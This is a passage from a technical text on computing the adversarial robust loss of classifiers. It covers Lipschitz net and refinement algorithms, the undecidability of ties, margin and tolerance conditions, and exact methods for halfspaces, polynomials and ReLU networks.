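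For f(z) = 0.3 + 2.5z, the uniform method uses 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 evaluations. The selective method, which splits only the undecided cells, uses 7. After the first halving, the score at 0.05 is 0.425, which exceeds Lτ = 0.25 and clears the right half of the ball. The second halving clears the right half of what remains, and the third clears the rest. If the input has a second coordinate that does not affect the score, the uniform method needs 85 evaluations and the selective method needs 29.

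The oldest method of this kind comes from global optimisation, the search for the highest or lowest value of a function that may have many local peaks and valleys. Piyavskii and Shubert published it in 1972. At every stage, the evaluations so far imply a lower bound on the score at each point z, namely the largest value of

y·f(p) − L‖z − p‖

over all evaluated points p. On a line, the graph of this bound looks like the teeth of a saw. The method always evaluates f next where the bound is lowest. Bouttier and colleagues describe the mirror-image version for maximisation and note that the bound is the best one that the available information allows.

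Between two neighbouring evaluated points p < q with scores a and b, the Lipschitz lower bound on the score is lowest at (p+q)/2 + (a−b)/(2L), where it equals (a+b)/2 − L(q−p)/2. The loss is determined once an evaluated score is negative or the lower bound is above zero everywhere.

In the running example, the score of 0.3 at z = 0 allows scores as low as −0.2 at both ends of the ball. Evaluating the ends gives 0.05 on the left and 0.55 on the right. The lower bound is now at least 0.175 everywhere on the right, but on the left it still falls to −0.075 at z = −0.075. Evaluating that point gives 0.1125, which raises the bound to at least 0.01875 on the whole ball, so four evaluations are enough to prove that the loss is 0.

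*Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) applies the sawtooth bound to neural networks. Its algorithm stops when the lowest evaluated score is within a chosen ε of the bound's lowest point, and it handles several input coordinates by nesting one-dimensional searches.

In higher dimensions, finding the lowest point of the sawtooth bound is itself hard. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, report that the running time is believed to grow like a power of the number of evaluations, with an exponent that rises with the dimension. They analyse a cell-splitting method that avoids this difficulty, and its own running time after N evaluations is of the order of N log N.

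They also work out how many evaluations each individual function requires. Their algorithms must return a point together with a certificate, a number that is guaranteed to bound the remaining error for every function with Lipschitz constant L. Rewritten for minimising the score over the ball B, the number of evaluations needed to certify an error of at most ε is nearly proportional to the integral

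∫_B dz / (y·f(z) − m + ε)ⁿ.

This applies to any function whose smallest Lipschitz constant is below L, and "nearly" refers to a logarithmic factor. If m is positive, an error below m establishes the sign, and with ε close to m the denominator is close to (y·f(z))ⁿ. The formula can then be interpreted as counting the balls needed to cover the region. An evaluation with a positive score v guarantees that the score stays positive within a ball of radius v/L, whose volume is proportional to (v/L)ⁿ, so covering a region where scores are near v takes a number of evaluations proportional to the region's volume divided by vⁿ.

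The hardest robust inputs to certify are therefore those whose score stays low over the whole ball, and constant functions are the extreme case. Bachoc and colleagues observe that one evaluation finds the optimum of a constant function, because every point is optimal, but certifying that optimum takes about (L/ε)ⁿ evaluations, because a higher value could lie between the evaluated points. Their lower bound holds even for an algorithm designed for one particular function, which may already have the right answer but must still use its evaluations to rule out all the other functions that would have produced the same scores.

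### Why the constant must be known

All of these methods use the numerical value of L. Knowing only that f has some finite Lipschitz constant isn't enough to confirm a loss of 0, because the hidden dip that makes black-box queries insufficient in general also has a finite slope. If every queried point is at least r away from some point c of the ball, a slope of only 2/r is enough for f to dip from 1 to −1 at c without changing any queried value.

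Bouttier and colleagues make the same argument using a tall, narrow spike. Without prior quantitative information about smoothness, no algorithm can take a desired accuracy as input and stop by itself with a result guaranteed to be that accurate. A program can still confirm a loss of 1 when m is negative, because finer and finer nets eventually contain a point with a negative score.

Some methods estimate L from the slopes between points already evaluated. For their sawtooth algorithm, Ruan and colleagues propose multiplying the largest such slope by a factor greater than 1. They argue that this does not affect convergence because the estimate eventually exceeds the true constant as the points fill the interval. But the algorithm stops after finitely many points, when the estimate may still be too low. If all the evaluated scores are equal, for example, the estimate is zero even if the score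 dips steeply between the points. Such an estimate can speed up the search for adversarial examples, but it cannot prove that there are none.

Underestimating L can cause a false certificate even when f has no hidden dip. For f(z) = 0.2 + 2.5z with ρ = 0.1, the worst-case score is −0.05. An algorithm that assumes L = 1 wrongly outputs 0, because the score at the centre, 0.2, exceeds Lρ = 0.1.

Overestimating L never produces a wrong answer, but it requires more evaluations. Doubling L from 5 to 10 in the worst-case example raises the number of points per axis from 6 to 11, and the total in two dimensions from 36 to 121. The gap between L and the smallest valid constant also affects how much an algorithm can infer from a single score. Bachoc and colleagues give an extreme example, a function in two or more dimensions that changes at exactly the rate L in every direction from the centre. The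 sawtooth method needs only two evaluations, one at the centre and one at the edge, because the score at the edge equals the bound. With any larger L, the number of evaluations needed grows without limit as the accuracy becomes finer.

A program that tries L = 1, 2, 4 and so on can therefore produce only conditional results, such as "the loss is 0 if the Lipschitz constant is at most 4". To remove the condition, the program needs information that the queries don't provide, such as the weights of a network.

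### Other limits on how fast the score changes

The net argument does not depend on the change being proportional to the distance. A modulus of continuity for f is a function ω such that

|f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ ω(‖z − z′‖),

where ω never decreases as the distance grows and ω(t) approaches 0 as t does. For a Lipschitz function, ω(t) = Lt. If an algorithm can compute some modulus, replacing Lτ by ω(τ) in the refinement algorithm leaves the proof unchanged, and the algorithm again halts on everything except ties. Bouttier and colleagues mention earlier studies of the Piyavskii–Shubert method that assume Hölder continuity, where ω(t) is a constant times a power of t, or uniform continuity, which only asserts that some modulus exists.

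The number of evaluations depends on the modulus of continuity. The square root of z is not Lipschitz near 0, where its slope is unbounded, but it has the modulus ω(t) = √t. With this modulus, γ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, a single net of radius τ needs √τ < 0.1, so the radius must be below 0.01, which takes 11 points per axis. Halving γ to 0.025 raises this to 41. For a Lipschitz function with L = 5, the same change raises the number only from 6 to 11. The number of points per axis grows like 1/γ² for the square root and like 1/γ for the Lipschitz function.

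If the algorithm has a program that computes f on real inputs, it can work out a modulus without further assumptions. The program reads approximations of z and returns f(z) to any requested accuracy, say to within 0.01. The algorithm can run it on finite lists of fractions that could be the first approximations of some input. Whenever the program returns a score after reading such a list, every input that fits the list has a score within 0.01 of the returned value, so the scores of any two of these inputs differ by at most 0.02.

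Each list of this kind corresponds to a small box of inputs. Since the program halts on every input in the ball, every point lies inside some box, and by compactness finitely many boxes cover the ball. The algorithm collects boxes until it can verify that they cover the ball. It then uses their corners to compute a distance τ such that any two points of the ball closer than τ lie in a common box and so have scores within 0.02 of each other. Repeating this for smaller and smaller error tolerances gives a modulus of continuity.

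If the score function is given as a program on real inputs, the robust loss can be computed in finite time without a Lipschitz constant. This does not contradict the undecidability result for program text, which concerns hypotheses that read exact fractions. A Lipschitz constant is still useful because it lets us calculate, before the search begins, how many evaluations will be enough. The compactness argument only guarantees that the collection of boxes will eventually be complete.

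Knowing the Lipschitz constant L also makes black-box access sufficient. Suppose a score function has a dip with a slope of a million. To return a score near the dip to within 2⁻ᵏ, a program must read the input to within about 2⁻ᵏ⁻²⁰, since a million is roughly 2²⁰. An algorithm that runs the program itself can count the extra binary digits of input it reads and infer how steep the function may be. With black-box access, the algorithm sees only the score, so it must be given L or another modulus of continuity.

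## Margin conditions and tolerance: dealing with ties

The refinement algorithm for Lipschitz scores halts on every input except a tie, where the worst-case score m is exactly zero. If ties can occur, no program computes the loss correctly on all inputs, even when the score has the smallest Lipschitz constant possible.

### Ties are undecidable

Let T be a machine, and let f_T be the constant score function whose value is 2⁻ᵏ if T halts after exactly k steps, and 0 if T never halts. Its Lipschitz constant is 0 because the function is constant. A program can also compute the score to within 2⁻ⁿ for any n. It runs T for n steps, then outputs 2⁻ᵏ if T halted at step k, and 0 if T hasn't halted. If T halts later, the true score is at most 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, so 0 is close enough.

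Here and in the examples below, the true label is +1 and a score of exactly zero counts as −1. The loss is then 0 if T halts and 1 if it never does, whatever the radius of the ball. A program that computed the loss from the program for f_T would therefore solve the halting problem. The same problem arises if zero counts as +1 instead, because the negative of f_T then has loss 1 exactly when T halts.

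Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) use the same coding in *δ-Decidability over the Reals* to prove that no algorithm can decide which computable constants are zero. (They write that the constant is zero if the machine halts, but by their definition it is zero if the machine never halts. The argument works either way.) So the obstacle already arises when a program compares a single real number with zero, even without searching a ball.

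Exact scores don't remove the problem in general, though they would let an algorithm settle a constant function with one query. Suppose the ball is the interval from −1 to 1, the algorithm knows that L = 2 is a valid Lipschitz constant, and the score is |z − p| with p = √2/2. The score is zero only at p, which is irrational, so an algorithm that submits only fractions never queries it. After finitely many queries, let ε be the smallest score so far. A second function, equal to |z − p| where that exceeds ε and to ε elsewhere, has the same scores at every queried point. It is positive everywhere and has loss 0, while the original has loss 1, so the algorithm gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one. If zero counts as +1, the same argument works with a second function that descends twice as steeply as the original within a distance of ε from p and reaches −ε at p.

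Ties can be rare. For the score 0.25 + 2.5z around x = 0, a tie occurs only at the radius 0.1. Ties still matter because a program can't recognise them and set them aside. For f_T, this would again mean deciding whether T halts.

### Four conditions called a margin

The 2019 remark by Gourdeau and colleagues names a large margin as a property that might help. "Margin" can refer to at least four conditions, which differ in whether they remove ties:

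- Gap condition: the worst-case score is at least γ or at most −γ.
- Pointwise margin: the score is at least γ in size, with either sign, at every point of the ball.
- Thickness: every region of one label inside the ball contains a smaller ball of radius r.
- Class separation: inputs from different classes lie at least a certain distance apart in the data.

The table gives test results for four scores on the ball from −0.1 to 0.1, with γ = 0.05 and r = 0.005. It has no column for class separation, which doesn't depend on the score function.

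| Score f(z) | Worst-case score | Loss | Gap condition | Pointwise margin | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 2.5z | 0.05 | 0 | holds | holds | holds |
| 0.2 + 2.5z | −0.05 | 1 | holds | fails | holds |
| 0.25 + 2.5z | 0 | 1 | fails | fails | fails |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | fails | fails | holds |

### The gap condition

If the Lipschitz constant is known and the gap condition holds, evaluations on a single net are enough to determine the loss, as in the earlier two-dimensional example with 36 evaluations. The refinement algorithm halts even if γ is unknown, but a known γ gives an advance bound on the number of evaluations.

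The assumption works by excluding the hard cases. Among the functions f_T, a gap of γ = 0.001 excludes those whose machine never halts or halts after more than 9 steps. All the remaining functions have loss 0.

γ is meaningful only relative to L, because multiplying the score by 100 multiplies both by 100. Their ratio γ/L is a distance between inputs. Suppose L is also valid slightly outside the ball. If m is at least γ, the score stays positive at every distance below ρ + γ/L from x. If m is at most −γ, we can move from the worst point towards x by almost γ/L and still find a wrong label. With L = 5, γ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the nearest wrong label is therefore either within about 0.09 of x or at least 0.11 away. The converse fails, because the constant score 0.01 has no wrong label at any distance but violates the gap condition.

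Under the gap condition, an algorithm can compute the robust loss from labels alone, but it needs more queries than it would with scores. If m is at most −γ, every net of radius below γ/L contains a wrong label. With scores, the radius could be almost 2γ/L. In the two-dimensional example, the label-only algorithm therefore uses 11 points per axis instead of 6, or 121 queries instead of 36. It only needs the half of the assumption that rules out m between −γ and 0, because if m is positive, however small, there is no wrong label to find.

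### A large score at every point

The pointwise margin is a much stronger assumption. It requires the score to be at least γ in absolute value everywhere, so a continuous score can't change sign within the ball. If it did, it would be zero somewhere on the line segment between a point where it is positive and a point where it is negative, and that segment lies inside the ball. One evaluation at x therefore determines the loss, without a Lipschitz constant or a value for γ.

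But under this condition the robust loss equals the ordinary loss, because the attacker can't succeed if the hypothesis labels x correctly. The condition therefore assumes what the computation was supposed to determine. It has some use if the perturbation set consists of several separate pieces, such as a ball around an image and a ball around its mirror image. The sign may then differ between pieces, so the algorithm needs one evaluation per piece.

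On exact fractions, by contrast, the pointwise margin condition is too weak to make the loss computable. A score defined only on fractions can jump from −1 to 1 at √2, because no fraction equals √2. Any classifier with labels −1 and +1 satisfies the condition with γ = 1 if we use its labels as scores. This includes the hypotheses built from the halting problem, whose loss is undecidable.

*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* describes a related definition from a 2009 paper by Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, in which a prediction counts as a mistake if its label is wrong or the absolute value of its score is less than some μ. This definition changes the loss instead of making an assumption about the hypothesis. If we apply it at every point of the ball, the loss is 0 exactly when m is at least μ. Ties then occur at μ instead of 0 and are just as undecidable.

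### Thick regions

Thickness means that if the ball contains any wrongly labelled point, it also contains a smaller ball of radius r in which every label is wrong. This condition concerns only labels, so it doesn't require a score function or a Lipschitz constant. A sufficiently fine net has a point in every such smaller ball, so querying the labels on the net determines the loss. In one dimension, thickness is the earlier assumption that every mislabelled interval has at least a known length.

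Let ρ = 0.1 and r = 0.02 in the maximum norm. The coordinates −0.06, −0.02, 0.02 and 0.06 are then enough on each axis, because every closed interval of length 0.04 inside the ball contains one of them. Two dimensions require 16 queries and no fewer, because 16 disjoint squares with sides of length 0.04 fit inside the ball, and any one of them could be the only mislabelled region. In n dimensions, the number is 4ⁿ, or about 10⁴⁷² for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

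Like the gap condition, thickness excludes some distances between x and the boundary. Suppose the boundary is a plane at distance d from x, and the perturbation set is a Euclidean ball of radius ρ around x. If d is less than ρ, the plane cuts off a cap of height ρ − d, and the largest ball that fits into the cap has radius (ρ − d)/2. Thickness therefore excludes inputs that are only slightly non-robust, with d between ρ − 2r and ρ, but allows inputs that are only slightly robust, with d just above ρ.

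Queries can't establish thickness, so the assumption has to come from knowledge of how the hypothesis is built.

### Attackers with limited precision

Instead of assuming that thin regions don't exist, one can ignore them. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* does this for the exact-in-the-ball loss by limiting the attacker's precision. The attacker may move x to a point z only if the ball of radius r around z lies inside the perturbation set, and the hypothesis and the target are each constant on that ball but disagree there. This restriction reflects the idea that some points near a boundary are too hard to reach, for instance because writing them down takes too many bits.

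The motivating example is learning a threshold between 0 and 1. An attacker with unlimited precision can produce counterexamples forever, each of which halves the interval of remaining thresholds and takes one more bit to write down than the last. According to the paper, unlimited precision is probably not a reasonable assumption in practice. With r = 0.001, the paper's formula implies that the best learner makes at most 8 mistakes.

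The paper also notes that limited precision can make robust learning trivial. A parity function is not constant on any ball of radius 1, so an attacker with r ≥ 1 can't produce any counterexample, and robust learning reduces to ordinary learning.

Limiting the attacker's precision doesn't make the loss computable by itself either. The corresponding constant-in-the-ball loss is 1 exactly if some ball of radius r inside the perturbation set has only wrong labels. Finitely many label queries can't confirm this, because one unqueried point in the ball may have the correct label. But if the net from the thickness argument contains no wrong label, every attacker with precision r fails, and if it contains one, an attacker with unlimited precision succeeds. When the only mislabelled regions are thin, both conclusions are true. Which one the net gives then depends on where its points lie.

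### Separation between classes

Class separation is a property of the data, so even when the classes are far apart, a particular hypothesis can fail under attack or produce ties. Suppose that all negative examples are at −1, all positive examples are at +1, and ρ = 0.5. A hypothesis that outputs +1 from 0 upwards has robust loss 0 at both points. A hypothesis with threshold 0.9 also labels both points correctly, but the attacker can move the positive example to 0.6, where the label is wrong. For the score z − 0.5, the worst-case score at +1 is exactly zero, which is a tie.

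*Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) defines the margin of a data distribution as the largest distance that a perfectly accurate linear classifier can keep between its boundary and the data. It calls a distribution linearly r-separable if some linear classifier has zero robust loss at radius r. Both definitions state only that a good classifier exists, and that classifier may not be the hypothesis whose loss we want to compute.

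Their main lower bound suggests that this difference matters for learned classifiers. For every learning algorithm and every sample size n, there is a well-separated distribution in d dimensions on which the expected robust loss is at least proportional to d/n. On the same distributions, the standard margin-maximising method has an expected ordinary loss of at most a constant times 1/n. In high dimensions, a learned classifier can therefore have a low ordinary loss on separated data but a much higher robust loss.

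Bhattacharjee and colleagues always measure the margin by Euclidean distance, even if the attacker's ball uses a different distance. Changing each pixel of a 784-pixel image by 1/28 moves the image by a Euclidean distance of exactly 1, so a Euclidean margin of 1 may protect against changes of only about 0.036 per pixel.

A margin on the data is easy to mistake for a margin on the perturbed data. An appendix to *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* withdraws a theorem from an earlier version that assumed a margin only at the data points. The theorem fails when the data are at −1 and 1, the target's boundary is at 0, and ρ = 1.5. The margin at the data points is 1, but the attacker can reach the boundary from both points and produce infinitely many counterexamples. The corrected theorem requires the margin at every point the attacker can reach.

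Separation guarantees that a suitable hypothesis exists. If positive and negative examples are at least 2R apart, let the score at z be half the distance to the nearest negative example minus half the distance to the nearest positive one. This score has Lipschitz constant 1, and at every example it has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least R. For ρ below R, the worst-case score at each example is at least R − ρ, so the gap condition holds for this hypothesis.

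### Accepting either answer near a tie

Another approach makes no assumption about ties but solves a weaker problem. Gao and colleagues develop it for logical statements about real numbers. These statements combine inequalities between computable functions using "and", "or", "for all" and "there exists", with every variable restricted to a bounded range. One example is "every z in the ball has a score above 0", which is true exactly when the loss is 0. The δ-strengthening of a statement replaces 0 with a small positive number δ, so the example becomes "every z in the ball has a score above δ".

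For any such statement and any δ, their algorithm reports either that the statement is true or that its δ-strengthening is false. For the robust loss, this means that the algorithm gives one of two answers:

- The loss is 0.
- Some point of the ball has a score of at most δ.

If m is positive but at most δ, both answers are correct and the algorithm may give either.

The proof turns the statement into a single number by replacing "for all" and "and" with a minimum, and "there exists" and "or" with a maximum. For the robust loss, this number is m. In slightly simplified form, the algorithm computes m to within δ/4 and compares the result with δ/2, so it never has to compare m itself with zero. If the result is at least δ/2, then m is at least δ/4 and therefore positive. Otherwise, m is less than 3δ/4 and therefore less than δ.

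With δ = 0.04, the algorithm computes m to within 0.01 and compares the result with 0.02. For the tie 0.25 + 2.5z, the result is at most 0.01, so the algorithm halts and reports a score of at most 0.04. For f_T, it reports a loss of 0 if T halts within 5 steps, and a score of at most 0.04 if T runs for 7 steps or more or never halts. If T halts after exactly 6 steps, either answer is possible. The algorithm doesn't solve the halting problem, because it gives the same answer for a machine that halts after a long time as for one that never halts.

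Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, propose that software that searches for solutions of a formula should report either that there are none or that a slightly relaxed version of the formula has one. If the formula describes an adversarial example, a report that none exists is always correct, but a relaxed solution may be a false alarm, a point with the correct label and a score just above zero. They argue that a false alarm is still informative, because a system that a tiny numerical change would make unsafe can hardly count as safe.

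Allowing a tolerance can remove the need to assume an unproven conjecture. In *Verisig*, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) study whether a neural network built from the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps every input in one given set to an output in another. For networks with several hidden layers, they show that the exact question is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem in number theory about the exponential function, is true. With a tolerance, the question is decidable whether or not the conjecture holds, because the sigmoid is computable. They also prove exact decidability for a single hidden layer, but only if certain exponentials, including eᵇ for each bias b in that layer, are rational. Since eᵇ is irrational for every non-zero rational b, the theorem does not cover networks with non-zero rational biases in that layer.

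A tolerant answer can still require a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues prove that the tolerant search for a solution is NP-complete for formulas with exponential and trigonometric functions. Their existence proof uses a net so fine that each function in the formula changes by less than δ/4 between neighbouring points, and the net's size grows exponentially with the number of variables.

The variables must also have bounded ranges. Gao and colleagues give a counterexample that carries over to the robust loss. Let the attacker choose any z from 0 upwards, and let the score be 1 − az, where a is 2⁻ᵏ if T halts after k steps and 0 if it never halts. If T never halts, the score is 1 everywhere. If T halts, the score falls without limit as z grows. The Lipschitz constant is at most 1 and no case is near a tie, yet the loss is undecidable. The net argument fails because no finite net covers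 an unbounded range.

### One program for both

The same algorithm works for both the gap condition and tolerance. The program from the two-dimensional example uses a net of radius τ, where Lτ < 2γ, and outputs 0 exactly when the smallest score s on the net is at least γ. Even without a gap, the net inequality guarantees that m > −γ if the output is 0 and m < γ if it is 1.

If the gap condition also holds, m can't lie between −γ and γ, so the program computes the exact loss. Gao and colleagues make the same observation about logical statements. Their algorithm becomes an exact decision procedure when δ is small enough that changing the inequalities by δ doesn't affect whether the statement is true.

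The threshold determines which kind of error can occur near a tie. With the threshold at γ, an output of 0 may be slightly wrong, since m could be −0.03 in the example. For a certificate of robustness, a 0 should always be correct, which it is if the program outputs 0 only when s exceeds Lτ. An output of 1 then means only that m is at most Lτ, about 0.083 in the example.

A tolerant algorithm can give different answers for the same hypothesis, which makes hypotheses harder to compare. Two programs may compute the same score function but return different approximations of it. If m is 0.02 and δ is 0.04, one program may lead to the estimate 0.019 and the other to 0.021, and the answers then differ. No tolerant algorithm can avoid this completely. If its answer depended only on m, it would compute a function from the real numbers to two answers, and every such computable function is constant.

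### Answering "unknown"

The refinement algorithm always halts if it stops at some smallest net radius τ and answers "unknown" when it has not reached a decision by then. When it gives this answer, the smallest score on the net lies between 0 and Lτ, which proves that m is within Lτ of zero. The operation of Crook and colleagues also has a third outcome, but in that case the program runs forever, and the user never learns whether waiting longer would help.

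This limit on answering "unknown" is essential because a program that always gives that answer never makes a mistake. But the limit can't be an exact rule. If we required "unknown" exactly when m lies between −0.01 and 0.01, the program would have to decide whether m is at most 0.01, and we would have created new ties at −0.01 and 0.01. Both "unknown" and a definite answer must therefore be acceptable for some range of values of m.

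The third answer is useful on ordinary computers too. Crook and colleagues note that floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every number to a fixed number of digits, can always decide whether two stored numbers are equal. But the result may be wrong for the real numbers they represent. If the program tracks its rounding errors, it can withhold a label when they become too large.

### Tolerance in the radius

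Gao and colleagues relax the inequalities but leave the ranges of the variables unchanged. We can also relax the radius. An algorithm must then report either that no wrong label occurs within ρ of x, or that one occurs within (1 + α)ρ, for a small α such as 0.1. If the nearest wrong label lies between these two distances, either answer is correct. Some learning theorists also use this relaxation to reduce the number of examples a learner needs.

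Relaxing the radius resolves the tie for 0.25 + 2.5z with ρ = 0.1. The larger ball spans −0.11 to 0.11, and searching it eventually finds a wrong label, for example at −0.105, where the score is −0.0125.

But enlarging the ball does not help with the constant scores f_T. If T halts, no label is wrong at any distance, and if T never halts, every label is wrong, so an algorithm that solved the relaxed problem would still solve the halting problem. A score that equals zero at one point well inside the ball and is positive everywhere else causes the same difficulty for black-box queries.

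Relaxing the radius is enough if the worst-case score drops by at least ℓ times the increase in the radius. A worst-case score of at most ℓαρ on the smaller ball then implies a worst-case score of zero or less on the larger one, so an algorithm can use the tolerant test on scores with δ = ℓαρ. For the score 0.3 + 2.5z, with ρ = 0.1 and α = 0.1, this gives δ = 0.025. The argument needs a lower bound on how fast the score falls, which the Lipschitz constant doesn't provide because it is only an upper bound.

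### Checking a gap in advance

A program can't check the gap condition exactly in general, because the score can equal the threshold γ. For a Turing machine T, let the score be the constant 1 − 2⁻ᵏ if T halts after k steps, and 1 if it never halts. The gap condition with γ = 1 then holds if and only if T never halts, which no program can decide for every T.

Gao and colleagues prove more generally that if the truth of a class of statements is undecidable, no program can decide which of them are δ-robust. They call a statement δ-robust if it is true, or if it remains false after every inequality in it is relaxed by δ. A statement that is not δ-robust must be false, and the tolerant algorithm decides whether a δ-robust statement is true. A program that decided δ-robustness could therefore be combined with the tolerant algorithm to decide every statement in the class. If the truth of every bounded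 statement in a language is decidable, then so is δ-robustness, but an exact answer can then be computed without checking it.

People often assume a gap without stating it. Gao and colleagues give the example of Flyspeck, a project to verify Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest packing of spheres. The project requires checking thousands of nonlinear inequalities, and they believe that using numerical methods to do this implicitly assumes that small errors don't change which inequalities hold.

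A program can confirm a gap for a single input after the search has ended, because the last net gives a lower bound on the size of m. By then the refinement algorithm has also computed the loss, so the gap is no longer needed.

For a whole distribution of inputs, random sampling gives a weaker guarantee in advance. Suppose we fix a hypothesis and a smallest net radius, draw 1,000 inputs independently from the distribution, and run the version of the search that can return "unknown". If it never returns "unknown" on the sample, then with 95% confidence it would do so on less than about 0.3% of inputs from the distribution. The guarantee applies only if the hypothesis was chosen without looking at the sampled inputs. An attacker who can choose the starting input as well as the perturbation may look for inputs on which the search returns "unknown".

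Sometimes the formula of the hypothesis makes a gap assumption unnecessary. For the score b + wz on a ball of radius ρ around 0, the worst-case score is m = b − |w|ρ. If b is a multiple of 0.01 and both w and ρ are multiples of 0.1, then m is a multiple of 0.01. A program that is given this information can find m exactly by computing it to within 0.004 and rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.01. For 0.25 + 2.5z with ρ = 0.1, the result is zero, so the program can report the tie, which the refinement algorithm could never confirm.

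## Hypotheses whose formula alone settles the loss

The refinement algorithm queries a score function with a known Lipschitz constant and never halts on a tie. If the hypothesis has a formula of a suitable form, a program can analyse the formula instead and compute the loss in every case, including ties, without assuming a margin. How much computation this takes depends on the operations in the formula. Here x, ρ and the numbers in the formula are rational, and a score of exactly zero still counts as −1.

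### Halfspaces

A halfspace has the score f(z) = w·z + b, where w·z is a weighted sum of the coordinates of z. Every point of the ball has the form x + ρu for some u of length at most 1, so

y·f(x + ρu) = y(w·x + b) + ρ·y(w·u).

The attacker controls only the last term. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*, is the largest value of w·u over all u of length at most 1. If u has length at most 1, so does −u, and the smallest value of y(w·u) is therefore −‖w‖*. This gives the worst-case score in closed form:

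m = y(w·x + b) − ρ‖w‖*.

The loss is 0 when m > 0 and 1 when m < 0. When m = 0, the loss is 1 if y = +1 and 0 if y = −1, because a score of zero gives the label −1.

The dual norm depends on the norm that defines the ball. In the maximum norm, the attacker can move every coordinate by ρ in whichever direction lowers y·f, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. For a Euclidean ball, it is the Euclidean length of w. If ρ limits the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates, the attacker lowers y·f most by changing only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, and that absolute weight is the dual norm.

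For example, let w = (3, −4), b = 1, x = (1, 0.5), y = +1 and ρ = 0.3. The score at x is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2.

| Distance | Dual norm of w | Worst-case score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any coordinate | 7 | 2 − 2.1 = −0.1 | 1 |
| Euclidean | 5 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum of all changes | 4 | 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 | 0 |

In the first row, the attacker moves x to (0.7, 0.8). With a Euclidean ball of radius 0.4, the worst-case score is zero, so the program reports a loss of 1. The Euclidean length of w can be irrational, as for w = (1, 1), but the program can avoid square roots by checking that y(w·x + b) is positive and that its square exceeds ρ²(w·w), which involves only fractions.

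The dual norm of w is also the smallest Lipschitz constant L of f, so the condition m > 0 is the same as the one-evaluation certificate y·f(x) > Lρ. This certificate never fails on a robust input for a halfspace, as it often does for a general Lipschitz score, because y·f can fall at rate L all the way to the edge of the ball. On a 784-pixel image, the calculation takes a few thousand arithmetic operations.

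### Polynomial scores

Polynomials allow curved boundaries. If f is a polynomial in the coordinates and y = +1, the loss on a Euclidean ball is 1 exactly when there exists a z with ‖z − x‖² ≤ ρ² and f(z) ≤ 0. This condition is a statement of real arithmetic, meaning that it combines polynomial equations and inequalities using "and", "or", "not", "there exists" and "for all". Alfred Tarski published a procedure in 1948 that decides every such statement.

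The procedure removes the quantifiers ("there exists" and "for all") one at a time, replacing each quantified statement with an equivalent condition on the remaining quantities. For example, if a ≠ 0, there exists a real z with az² + bz + c = 0 exactly when b² − 4ac ≥ 0. When no variables remain, the program only has to compare fractions.

In one dimension, Sturm's theorem is enough, because it counts a polynomial's distinct real roots in an interval. Take f(z) = 4z⁴ − 4z² + 1 on the ball from −1 to 1, with y = +1. The score equals (2z² − 1)², so it is never negative and is zero only at the irrational points ±√2/2. The refinement algorithm would run forever on this tie. The score is 1 at both ends of the ball, so by continuity a wrong label exists exactly when f has a root between them.

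Sturm's method counts the roots. It starts with f and its derivative, 16z³ − 8z, then repeatedly divides the second-last polynomial by the last and appends the remainder with its sign reversed, stopping when the remainder is zero. Here it appends only 2z² − 1. At z = −1 the three polynomials have the signs +, −, +, so the sign changes twice. At z = 1 all three are positive, so it never changes. The difference, 2, is the number of distinct roots in the ball, so the loss is 1.

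The computation becomes impractical with many variables. The running time of Tarski's original procedure grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Collins's 1975 method is doubly exponential in the number of variables n, growing roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Computing the robust loss requires only "there exists" statements, which later algorithms can decide in time singly exponential in the number of variables. Even this is far too slow for 784 pixels.

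Some exponential growth is probably unavoidable, even for polynomials of degree two. Consider the NP-complete problem of dividing whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ into two groups with equal sums. Let the perturbation set be the maximum-norm ball of radius 1 around 0, and let

f(z) = n − (z₁² + … + zₙ²) + (a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ)².

No coordinate exceeds 1 in absolute value, so f is never negative in the ball. f is zero only if every coordinate is 1 or −1 and the weighted sum is zero. The signs then divide the weights into two groups with equal sums. For the label +1, the loss is therefore 1 if and only if such a division exists.

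### ReLU networks

A ReLU unit receives a weighted sum t and outputs s = max(0, t), which is equivalent to "t ≥ 0 and s = t, or t < 0 and s = 0". Joining these statements for all units gives a formula whose length is proportional to the size of the network. The formula multiplies unknowns only by fixed weights, never by each other, so it belongs to the language of real addition, which is much simpler than Tarski's.

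*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, a preprint from September 2026, organises its results around this observation, which it combines with a 1985 theorem by Sontag. The theorem links the complexity of a statement of real addition to the number of times the statement alternates between "there exists" and "for all". The statement "some point of the ball has a wrong label" needs only "there exists", so deciding whether it is true is in NP. Certifying a loss of 0 is the opposite problem, so it is in co-NP, the class of problems in which a "no" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly.

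The short proof of a wrong label is a list of the active units, those with t ≥ 0. Once this list is fixed, the network is linear on the corresponding region, and linear programming can find its lowest score there. If the ball uses the maximum norm, the lowest score occurs at a corner whose coordinates are fractions, so the method can settle ties.

For example, take f(z) = ReLU(3z − 1) + ReLU(1 − 3z) on the ball from 0 to 1, with y = +1. If the first unit is active and the second is not, then z > 1/3 and f(z) = 3z − 1. The lowest score on this region, including its boundary, is exactly 0 at z = 1/3, so the loss is 1. For a Euclidean ball, a program can find the wrongly labelled point nearest to x in each region. The point's coordinates are again fractions, so the program can compare its squared distance from x with ρ² exactly.

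Trying every combination of active units always gives the answer, but 30 units have more than a billion combinations. The NP-completeness proof by Barceló and colleagues concerns attackers who flip bits. When inputs are real numbers, the attacker can also use values between 0 and 1, so a hardness proof for that case has to show that these values don't help the attacker.
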